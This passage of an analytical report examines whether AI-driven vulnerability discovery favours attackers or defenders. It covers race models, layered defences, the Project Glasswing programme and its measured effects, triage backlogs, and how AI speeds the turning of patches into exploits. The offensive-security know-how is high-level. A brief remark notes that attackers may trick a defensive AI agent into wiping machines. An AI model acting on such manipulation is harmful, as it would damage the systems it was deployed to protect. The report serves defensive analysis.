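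Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the costs of producing, proving, prioritising and fixing flaws. They argue that attention should move from attackers' stocks of zero-days to how many repairs defenders can complete. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suggest the immediate problem may already be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

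But the chance of the attacker winning is only one measure. Another is how long attackers have a flaw they can use. The average time until the fix is in place is 1/d + f, and the average time until either the fix arrives or the attackers find the flaw is P/a. The difference between them is the average time for which attackers hold a usable flaw, counting zero when they lose the race:

| Searches (a and d) | Fix time (f) | Attacker wins | Average time attackers hold the flaw |
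|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 37 days | 55% | 202 days |
| 10 a year | 37 days | 82% | 43 days |
| 10 a year | 4 days | 55% | 20 days |

Between the first row and the second, attackers win more often but hold each flaw for about a fifth as long. This is worse for a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year, or a state that stockpiles flaws for a future war, but better for a criminal who can strike quickly, because 43 days is plenty. The operator of the PaperCut campaign needed about four hours to get from a supplier's notice to a first victim. Most organisations have more to fear from quick criminals than from patient spies, so the attacker's chance of winning is probably a better guide for them than how long the attacker holds each flaw.

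The toy model is too favourable to defenders in one respect. It assumes that attackers search at the same rate throughout, but a published fix shows them where to look, and many systems receive it late. In reality, a would rise sharply during the last part of f.

### New code and shared discoveries

The race so far concerns one flaw, but programmers introduce new ones every day. Suppose 100 new flaws are introduced each year and the same race follows for each. At the original speeds, attackers would hold about 55 usable flaws at any one time. If searches became ten times faster and fixes no faster, that number would eventually fall to about 12.

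The attackers' stock of usable flaws would rise from 55 to about 85 in the first five weeks before falling to 12. When the faster tools arrived, there would be a backlog of old flaws that neither side had found. Attackers could use each one as soon as they found it, while defenders would wait 37 days for their first new fixes to take effect. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts the same kind of bumpy transition, and it happens in the model even though the defenders' tools improve as much as the attackers' and on the same day.

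The long-run gain also depends on how much software people write. Lohn notes that AI may speed up software development, giving attackers more to attack. If ten times as many flaws entered circulation each year, attackers with the faster tools would hold about 118, twice as many as before AI. If a little under five times as many entered, attackers would hold the same number as before AI. Nobody knows how AI will change the number of flaws, since it may write cleaner code than people do, but more of it.

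This makes the software's supplier the most important defender in the model. If it removes nine flaws in ten before release, only 10 of the 100 enter the race. Even with slow fixes, attackers would win about eight of those a year, compared with 55 before the faster tools. Richard Horne of the NCSC similarly thinks AI's effect on the search for flaws could be positive in the longer term if technology suppliers use the tools too, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

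Attackers and defenders may also find the same flaws because they use similar models. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimised tools might overlap more in what they find than human researchers, who each have their own habits, and that this would favour defenders. It clearly does in their model. If both sides find the same five of ten flaws, the defender can patch every flaw the attacker has found.

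Overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find helps defenders less when fixes take time. If both sides run the same model on the same day and find the same flaw, attackers always have the full 37 days to exploit it before it is fixed. Overlap still helps defenders a lot if they run the model some weeks earlier or can fix flaws in days. Otherwise, it mostly ensures that attackers know about every flaw the defenders find.

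The overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find may grow as models approach the limit of what anyone can find in a given program. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a defender near that limit can no longer count on having the better model, so the outcome depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. The lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models would then help defenders much less than it does now.

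### Does an attacker need only one success?

The most familiar argument that attackers have the advantage is that defenders must protect everything, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, treats this as one of the structural advantages attackers have historically had.

The usual reply is that a well-defended network has many barriers, and an attacker must get past all of them. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, worked out what this is worth. Suppose a network has n defences, each fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts. The chance of at least one break-in is

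L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If a defender has ten rather poor defences, each of which fails 43% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 0.43^10, or about 1 in 4,600, so five attempts have roughly a 0.1% chance of success. If AI allows five million attempts, the defender can keep the risk at 0.1% by going from ten defences to 27. Each tenfold increase in attacks requires fewer than three extra defences, so more attacks alone are a weaker threat than they sound.

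Improving attacks helps the attacker more than increasing their number. If AI raised the chance of each defence failing from 43% to 60%, the five attempts would together have a 3% chance of success. At the 43% failure rate, the attacker would need 28 times as many attempts to have the same chance.

Speed works in a similar way when defenders rely on catching the intruder instead of blocking it. In Lohn's version of this case, the chance that an attacker gets through unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate of detection, τ is the time the attacker needs for each defence and n is the number of defences. If both sides become ten times faster, λτ stays the same and so does the chance for each attack, though attackers can fit more attacks into a year. Suppose instead that there are ten defences and λτ starts at 1. If only the attacker doubles its speed, its chance of getting through rises almost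 150-fold, from 0.005% to 0.7%.

He also modelled attackers that learn, so a defence stays broken once they have beaten it. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection at each attempt, 100,000 separate attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of even one undetected break-in. This encouraging result depends on someone noticing the attacker and then repairing everything it broke. With no chance of detection, every attacker that keeps trying eventually gets through, however many layers there are. AISI's Zero Energy network was close to that case, because its machines were hardened but nobody was watching them.

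The assumption that the defences fail independently is harder to meet. A stolen administrator's password may get an intruder through six of the ten layers at once. Real networks also have many routes in, and not all of them have ten layers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker must pass every barrier on a route (the ANDs) but can use any route (the OR). If the ten-layer network also has a forgotten server with only two defences, and an attacker has the same 43% chance of passing each, a single attempt by that route succeeds 18% of the time, regardless of the ten layers elsewhere.

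The familiar argument is therefore right about an attacker's choice of route but wrong about what happens along that route. Because cheap AI agents are well suited to trying every route, a complete inventory of systems is worth more than an eleventh layer of defence on the best-protected system.

### What defenders have on their side

There are good arguments on both sides. CNAS starts from the attackers' historical advantages, while AISI and NCSC have written about how organisations can "retain a defender advantage" as AI improves.

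Defenders can see their own code. Lohn gives the example of searching a gigabyte of software for flaws. A defender can take its time and run the search on its own powerful computers, but an intruder inside the network cannot run it there or send the files out for analysis without risking detection. However, much of the world's software is open source, so attackers can search it on their own machines without touching a victim's systems. They can also buy a copy of a commercial program and study it there, though this is slower without the source code.

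Defenders also control the network under attack. They can record what happens on it, change its layout, lock an account after several wrong passwords, and require a person's approval before anyone deletes or transfers a large amount of data. An attacker cannot get round the approval rule by acting faster, but might do so by deceiving the person. One counterargument is that many defenders hardly know their own networks. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once ran the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his people put in the time to know a network better than those who designed and secured it. An AI model could help a small company learn its own network for the first time, but it could also help an intruder learn it. If the company lets a defensive agent wipe machines or shut down services, an attacker may also trick the agent into doing so.

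Defenders also far outnumber attackers, so a discovery that helps defenders can benefit more people. When someone spots a new attack, security companies can update their products to recognise it everywhere, and one fix to a popular program can protect every user. Attackers who share their methods as widely alert defenders to them. But a fix protects only those who install it, some hardware faults are difficult to fix, and small organisations without technical staff benefit last.

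Defenders can also limit the damage in advance by keeping backups, paper records or a manual way of working. Lohn points out that AI may weaken these fallbacks. A vehicle built without a steering wheel would be difficult to control manually, and staff who have relied on an automated system for years may no longer know how to work without it.

### What attackers have on theirs

Attackers can tolerate failed attempts. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a shortage of skilled people has protected most organisations for over a decade. An attacker could tailor an attack to a few rich victims or send the same crude attack to thousands, and security planning assumed that nobody had the resources to tailor attacks to thousands. An AI agent can do this for little extra cost, which makes it worthwhile to attack obscure systems that were never worth a skilled person's time.

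However, every failed attempt may reveal the attacker's methods and the computers it works from, which defenders can share with one another. In Lohn's model of learning attackers, the drawback of persistence is the risk of detection, and an attacker who makes 100 times as many attempts gives defenders 100 times as many chances to learn. This protects organisations in a warning-sharing network much better than those outside it.

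Attackers don't need anyone's approval. A hospital must test an update before installing it, because a bad one can stop the hospital working. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. Public bodies may also need months of paperwork to buy a new tool, and Lohn remarks that an intruder can load an AI tool onto a classified network without following the procedures its owners must. Where approval causes most of the delay, faster technology helps attackers more than defenders.

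Organisations can change this more easily than most of the other asymmetries. They can authorise some responses in advance, or approve a whole line of products instead of each new version. AI may help to test updates for side effects. Lohn adds that attackers already exploit opportunities quickly, and often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms, so defenders may have more to gain from extra speed. He thinks they would gain mainly by installing protections widely, since developing them is already fast. That is reasonable for patches delayed by a lack of staff time, but much less so for patches delayed because the machine cannot be taken out of service.

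If both sides end up with comparable tools, these lists may matter less than whatever AI still can't do. A 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that the advantage will then move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and insiders. Insiders help attackers, but specialist knowledge of a power station or water plant should help defenders, whose staff already have it.

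### Should defenders automate attack themselves?

Zhuo and colleagues argue that, given the attackers' advantages, defenders must build AI agents to attack the defenders' own systems first. Defensive tools can list the flaws in a system but are poor at predicting which ones an attacker would use and how. Human penetration testers already attack systems to find this out, but Zhuo and colleagues claim that only offensive AI agents can do so at the scale of AI-driven attacks.

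They argue that refusing to build such agents would not keep criminals from getting them, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. They want tests that cover a whole attack, since existing ones leave out important steps such as combining several exploits. They also want developers to train agents specifically to find flaws in real software, instead of running a general model through a fixed sequence of steps. They would confine these agents to audited cyber ranges and pass on what the agents learn to agents that can only defend.

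The toy model gives this some support. An attacking agent can show a team which flaws matter, though it doesn't make a given fix any faster. If a team can repair ten flaws a month and has a list of 100, knowing which ten an attacker could use shortens f for those ten. NCSC's plans are consistent with this. According to Futurescot, NCSC has set out a vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks, while warning that frontier AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers.

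*Vulnerabilities and exploits* accepts that finding flaws will eventually favour defenders, but argues that writing exploits favours attackers, with one defensive exception. The distinction is useful because a defender can often fix a flaw without proving that someone could exploit it. Offensive agents are most valuable to defenders who have more flaws than they can fix, as most large organisations do.

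Keeping such agents in the right hands would be difficult. Governments would run some of them, and may prefer to keep the flaws they find for use against rivals. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* models states that must choose between reporting flaws to suppliers and saving them for attack, and concludes that at least one state will always have an incentive to choose attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing flaws as one defender, but a state that stockpiles flaws is in effect on the attackers' side, even when its own hospitals run the same software.

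The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up attacks, because the technology has both uses, and may shift the balance between attack and defence in sometimes unpredictable ways. It lists how to steer that balance towards safety as one of many open questions, and leaves policymakers, investors and researchers to judge whether a given defensive tool does more good than harm.

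The toy model shows why that judgement is hard even with perfect information. Suppose a programme of offensive research makes defenders ten times faster at finding flaws, and enough of it leaks to make attackers five times faster. If fixes still took 37 days, attackers would win the race 60% of the time, up from 55%, even though defenders had gained twice as much speed. But attackers would hold each flaw for about one month on average, down from nearly seven months.

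## Do defenders who have the strongest models find flaws before attackers do?

In the toy model of the race to find a flaw, defenders did best when only they searched faster. In April 2026 Anthropic tried something similar with real software through Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model for finding flaws, only to selected defenders. The project is the best test so far of whether a better model helps defenders find flaws before attackers do.

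### Who got the model

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared its new model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. The eleven other launch partners were the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security and networking companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

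The partners were to use the model defensively, on their own code and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications, and each member had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so any head start would be short.

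Chinese and Russian companies could not join the programme, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who search other companies' software for flaws to earn bounties could not join either. These exclusions made it possible to study the programme almost like an experiment.

### How Mosk measured the effect

Mosk collected 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. The 720 without a CVE entry appear only in China's national database. He recorded whose products each flaw affected, who found it (where known), and whether attackers later used it. He compared 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it.

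His method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a firm with the model goes from 10 disclosures a month to 30, while a firm without it goes from 2 to 3, a 50% increase. If the first firm's disclosures would also have grown by 50% without the model, they would have reached 15 a month, so access accounts for the doubling from 15 to 30.

Although one firm is much bigger than the other, the comparison is valid if both would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. That may not be true, because Anthropic picked large American companies whose software much of the world uses, rather than choosing partners at random. If those companies were also hiring more security staff that spring, or adopting other AI tools, the method would count the results as an effect of Mythos Preview.

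Mosk used Chinese firms as the main comparison because they could not get the model at any point. Many other firms may have received it in June. His main results, with 95% confidence intervals worked out from his standard errors, are:

| Type of flaw | Disclosures relative to Chinese firms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2 times | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| High-impact | 2.5 times | 1.7 to 3.8 |
| Usable remotely without a password | 2.1 times | 1.5 to 3.0 |
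| Memory errors | 1.9 times | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Complex weaknesses | 2.1 times | 1.3 to 3.2 |

The last two rows show that the model also found harder flaws. AI finds memory errors most easily because they crash the program, which confirms the finding. No automatic test can confirm a complex weakness, such as a missing permission check, because the searcher has to understand what the software is supposed to do.

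The doubling describes a typical firm, since the main estimate gives each firm equal weight. The total for the 13 firms rose more, from an average of 29 disclosures per firm each month to 116, while the Chinese total rose by less than a quarter. Microsoft and Google account for about 70% of the 13 firms' increase. The Linux Foundation went from about nine disclosures a month to about ten by the summer, and CrowdStrike disclosed almost nothing before or after.

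The firms do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Fixes did not slow down either. For flaws reported to suppliers through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But these measures cover only flaws that suppliers had fixed and disclosed, so they would not show a growing queue of unfixed ones.

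### How much of the rise was due to the model?

The result holds up under several checks. Mosk found no effect when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. The estimate stays between 2.0 and 2.4 times as many disclosures when any one of the 13 firms is left out, so no single company produces the result. Ordinary standard errors can be too small with so few treated firms, but several methods designed for that situation also put the chance of seeing such a large difference by luck below 1%.

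China's disclosure rules are a more serious worry. Suppliers there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. The rules affect how much Chinese firms disclose, but they date from 2021, so they would distort the comparison only if the authorities had tightened them around April 2026. Chinese suppliers published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before. The share published through independent bodies, which don't need the supplier's consent, stayed at about 60%. Chinese authorities may still have held back flaws that never reached any public database.

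Chinese firms are also an odd comparison for Microsoft. Five of them, led by two router makers, account for about two thirds of the group's disclosures, and the average firm disclosed fewer than one flaw a month. When the comparison includes only the 27 best-known Chinese firms, the estimated increase falls from 120% to about 90%.

Mosk therefore also compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, stopping in May, before the programme expanded. This gives an increase of only 40%, with an interval from a small fall to a doubling. But one of the 26 firms, Cloudflare, was using Mythos Preview by May, and others may have been among the 40 or so unnamed organisations. Including users of the model in the comparison group makes the model look less useful than it is. The comparison also covers only two months after the launch, and most of the rise came later.

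Another result suggests that Mythos Preview was not the whole cause. In February 2026 Anthropic released an ordinary model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Chinese firms also could not use. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the increase he attributed to Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. The split is rough, because partners had early access to Mythos Preview in March, which he counted in the earlier period.

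The firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm each month to 32, as one would expect if the model helped them. But reports from outsiders rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms, and independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview. Some of these outsiders may have been partners searching one another's products. Most had not been credited with a flaw in 2024, and many of them probably used publicly available AI.

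The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is uncertain. The finding also comes from one preprint by a single author, covering six months.

### Did the defenders get there first?

A flaw is worth finding only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Mosk measured how often attackers used flaws with two catalogues of exploited flaws, one from the American cyber security agency CISA and the other from the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards that share fell by 0.92 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. The standard error is 0.44, so the true fall could be close to zero.

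This fall could happen because firms disclose more flaws, even if attackers exploit as many as before. Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. If the firms then disclose 2,200 flaws and attackers again exploit 14, the share drops by 0.76 points to 0.64%.

Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk attributes the lower share of exploited flaws to dilution by a larger total, and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". In his abstract, he concludes more boldly that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is true, but it would also be true if the additional flaws were ones that no attacker would ever have used.

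If defenders were finding flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days in their products should fall, because attackers would have fewer unknown flaws to use. Mosk found no significant change. But the partners have only about four zero-days a month, so his estimate is consistent with anything from a 73% fall to an 84% rise relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

Six months is also too soon to expect much. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer. RUSI cites earlier research by the think tank RAND, which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after private discovery. If that still holds, attackers in 2026 were largely using old exploits. Defenders may have made some of the attackers' unused exploits useless without outsiders knowing, since a spy agency doesn't announce that it has lost one.

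The disclosures could also have helped attackers by showing them where to look, but so far they don't seem to have. The number of the partners' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, but attacks did not rise with it. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that pay best. That was a fair description of human attackers, but cheap agents like those in the PaperCut campaign could increase that capacity.

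The programme may also have helped some firms outside it. Among 7,237 outside researchers active in 2024, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch than those who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The effect is small, about one fewer flaw in the partners' products every two years even for researchers who had concentrated on them, and part of the decline may have begun before Glasswing. Still, researchers who move from Microsoft's code to a smaller company's are searching code that fewer people have examined.

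### Ten thousand findings, and how many are real

Other counts show the same timing as Mosk's. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations published around 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's announcement. Epoch AI had no comparison group, so its count is weaker evidence about the cause. Schneier on Security (2026) pointed out in September that nobody knows how high the numbers will go or how quickly they will fall.

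Anthropic claimed in its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, across all severities.

Both figures could be right. Suppliers usually wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw so they can fix it first, and many flaws never get a CVE entry. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, but published only about one CVE a month that summer. Most of its software runs on its own machines, so it can fix a flaw without telling anyone. Outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000, and Anthropic did not say who rated the severity of the partners' findings.

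It gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Open-source findings by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real, and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |

About 91% of the 1,752 reported flaws that were checked were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. From this Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total. The projection assumes that the checked reports were typical of the rest, but Anthropic did not explain how its reviewers chose them. If they began with the most convincing reports, a smaller share of the rest will be real and serious.

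Nearly five months after the launch, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reported that Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings but had recorded only 2,736 in its public ledger (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject, but it did not produce the maintainers' ratings.

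Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim, by then, that 91.4% of its checked findings were real, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). Withdrawals should instead be compared with the whole ledger. The 245 withdrawals are 9% of it, close to the error rate implied by Anthropic's claim. A better objection is that the error rate could rise, since maintainers had yet to settle most of the reports, and that reviewers had already removed some false findings before the rest reached the ledger. Garrity's criticism of the bookkeeping is stronger, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as its ledger.

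In at least 18 cases in his analysis, the flaw had already been patched by the time Anthropic reported it. Some of these fixes may have been accidental, for instance when a programmer rewrote the faulty code for another reason. But if other people were finding the same flaws within months, attackers could be finding them too, and each week a flaw waits in a queue gives them more time.

The queue exists because someone has to triage every finding, which means reproducing the fault, deciding whether an attacker could use it, and checking whether it has already been fixed. If each of the 26,153 findings took two hours, triage alone would occupy one person for about 30 years. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people, and dismissing a wrong report takes almost as long as confirming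 a right one.

Botcrawl's summary of Cloudflare's experience describes another form of this problem. Models hedge, so an engineer spends an hour on a report that something "possibly" goes wrong before being able to dismiss it. Mythos Preview reduced this noise when it attached a working proof to a finding, but Cloudflare still had to build further checking stages around it.

### One flaw in 178,000 lines

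The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for him, and he described the result on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, in May 2026. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real.

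Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He had a good basis for comparison, because earlier AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. But he acknowledged that those tools had already found the easier bugs. A single scan of one program can't show what the model would have found in curl a year earlier, or what it would find if run fifty times. He later added, in daniel.haxx.se (2026), that the low count resulted from decades of work and did not mean that curl had no security problems left.

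By contrast, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Firefox is also heavily scrutinised, so careful maintenance doesn't fully explain curl's result. A browser is a far larger program, with more places for flaws to occur. RUSI notes that nobody published the severity of the 271, whereas 14 of the 22 that the earlier model found were high-severity.

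Stenberg thinks all modern AI models are much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers, and that any project that has never used an AI model will probably find a huge number of flaws with one. He doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than the others. Cloudflare liked it more than he did, but its tests partly support him. Other frontier models run through the same tooling found "a fair number" of the same bugs, though they fell short at combining several minor bugs into one serious attack.

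In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how well models write working exploits, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. A working exploit helps defenders choose what to fix first and makes false findings easier to spot. But a team that only wants to find and repair as many flaws as possible may do nearly as well with a model it can buy.

The UK government also concluded, after piloting frontier models in its own cyber defence, that the model mattered less than how people used it. Teams did best when they gave models narrow tasks within a fixed sequence of steps and involved a human expert in important decisions. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that a second phase will cover more departments and software whose source code is not public. The potential issues that the NCSC found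 through Project DROMOS need the same triage.

Defenders were also using AI to find flaws well before Glasswing. Google announced in 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and that test programs written by AI had found another in the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is similar to Glasswing. Anthropic sells a scanning tool, Claude Security. In its first three weeks, customers used it with a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code.

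Attackers can also use publicly available models, so the defenders' lead is probably longest for flaws that only the strongest model can find or prove. For other flaws, the outcome depends on who looks first. Stenberg wrote that a project that doesn't scan its own code leaves attackers the time and opportunity to find what it has missed.

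## Can flaws be fixed as fast as they are found?

Finding a flaw before attackers do protects nobody until the fix is running on the affected machines. In the toy model of the race for one flaw, faster searching on both sides helped attackers as long as fixes still took 37 days. Real delays depend on a series of steps carried out by different people, and AI has sped up the early steps much more than the later ones.

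### From report to installed fix

| Step | Who does it | Where AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Validate | The supplier or, for open-source software, its maintainers | Models can attach a working proof, but they also produce many false reports |
| Write the fix | The same people | Good results on flaws that are easy to test for |
| Test | The supplier, then each customer | Writing tests and checking patches |
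| Release | The supplier, then companies that repackage the software | Little so far |
| Install | Whoever runs the system | Matching updates to the machines that need them |

Suppliers that scan their own products with AI will ship more patches and ship them sooner. But this does not help customers install them faster, as Daniel Bechenea of the security company Pentest-Tools points out in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. Mosk found that firms with Mythos Preview repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, which is therefore good news only about the supplier's part of the process.

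Suppliers themselves can be slow to release a fix. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, working partly with OpenAI's models, told PHP's developers about a way to take over a web server without logging in, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days later. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the developers had known of the underlying problem for two years. They had not thought it urgent, and had debated how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. The fix changed nearly 200 files and took more than 10,000 lines of code, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Richter (2026) in *AI Found Catastrophic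 Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*.

AI turned a problem that people had considered harmless into a working attack, but the developers still had to decide which extensions they were willing to break to fix it.

### Can AI write the fixes?

The best-known test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025. The teams' systems had to find and patch flaws in C and Java programs without human help. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) reports that Team Atlanta won and that Buttercup, now an open-source project, came second. By DARPA's count, the seven finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or about 80%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the contest is a poor guide to what AI can repair now.

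It was also a favourable test. Many of the flaws made the program crash, so a system could check its patch by repeating the input and seeing whether the program crashed again. This reveals little about whether the patch breaks something elsewhere, which was the difficulty with PHP. Automation also introduces new faults. Team Atlanta had added a safeguard to stop its system from editing the organisers' test files, but the names of the contest folders triggered it on every challenge. The team fixed this just in time.

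There is less evidence about AI-written fixes in ordinary use. Anthropic's figure of more than 2,100 flaws patched in three weeks covers customers' own code, which they can change without waiting for a supplier. It doesn't show how much of each patch a person had to rewrite. AI probably shortens the work on small, well-understood mistakes, which are the majority. Fixes that need a redesign take the longest, and nobody has shown that AI can do them.

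### Why a fix helps attackers

Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see which lines changed and work out what was wrong. This is easiest with open-source software, where both versions are public, but skilled people can also do it with commercial programs. From the day a supplier releases a fix, attackers can therefore use it to find the flaw, which remains in every system that hasn't installed the fix.

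CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, says that most of the exploitation Amazon saw in the past came after somebody had published a demonstration exploit. Few attackers had the skill to write their own, so the rest waited. He thinks AI has made it easier to turn a patch or a security notice into a working exploit, so more attackers can act within hours or even minutes of the details appearing, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*, which relays a report in Wired.

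The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst with more than ten years' experience, used a language model to turn the published changes to React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour. This used to take experienced people days. Because Anand is an expert, his result doesn't show how much AI would help a beginner.

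Attackers were about as quick with a flaw in the website software WordPress that July. WordPress published its fix on 17 July, and ELLIO, a company that runs decoy systems on the internet, recorded the first probe at 08:12 UTC the next morning. Mass exploitation was under way by midnight. It is hard to say how much of this was done with AI, or even how much was the attackers' own work, because security researchers had published many demonstration exploits almost immediately.

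Harder flaws still take skill to exploit. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working exploit for the PHP flaws and asked them to adapt it to a different installation. Claude Mythos 5.1 took 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol took 6 hours 10 minutes. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open-weight models failed at the first step. This is one company's test on one flaw, but if it is typical, attackers limited to open-weight models can't yet turn every patch into an attack. That protection will last only until open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

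### The PHP flaws before and after the patch

Moses reported in October that MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoy systems, had recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. The attempt came through a commercial anonymising service, which made Amazon think the attacker was malicious. Amazon's analysts found the attempt only on 21 October, when they searched old records, and they do not know how the attacker learned of the flaws.

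The PHP Foundation had been keeping the details secret until the release, but brought the release forward by a day after the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating on 20 October. According to the timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit that evening, and the software company Chainguard released a fixed version more than six hours early on the 21st.

Neither slip explains the attempt on 17 October, and Chainguard's came too late to explain the next attempts. Amazon found several exploits in use from about 02:00 UTC on the 21st, twelve hours before the patch and more than five hours before Chainguard's release. Differences between the exploits suggested more than one attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. These attackers cannot have worked from the finished patch. More exploits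 appeared within hours of the patch's release, and attackers used them on Amazon's decoys almost immediately. These later exploits are the ones that fit Moses's account of AI and patches.

Keeping a flaw secret for weeks is also riskier when many people search with similar tools. Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Researchers agreed to keep a Linux flaw secret for five days, but it became public within hours because others had independently found the same type of flaw. The makers of cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, privately warned hosting companies about a flaw in April, and a working exploit was public 27 hours later, according to R-fx Networks. PHP's developers kept a flaw secret for 67 days, from Calif's report to the first known attempt to exploit it. They needed that time to write the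 patch, but it also gave others time to find the flaw or hear about it.

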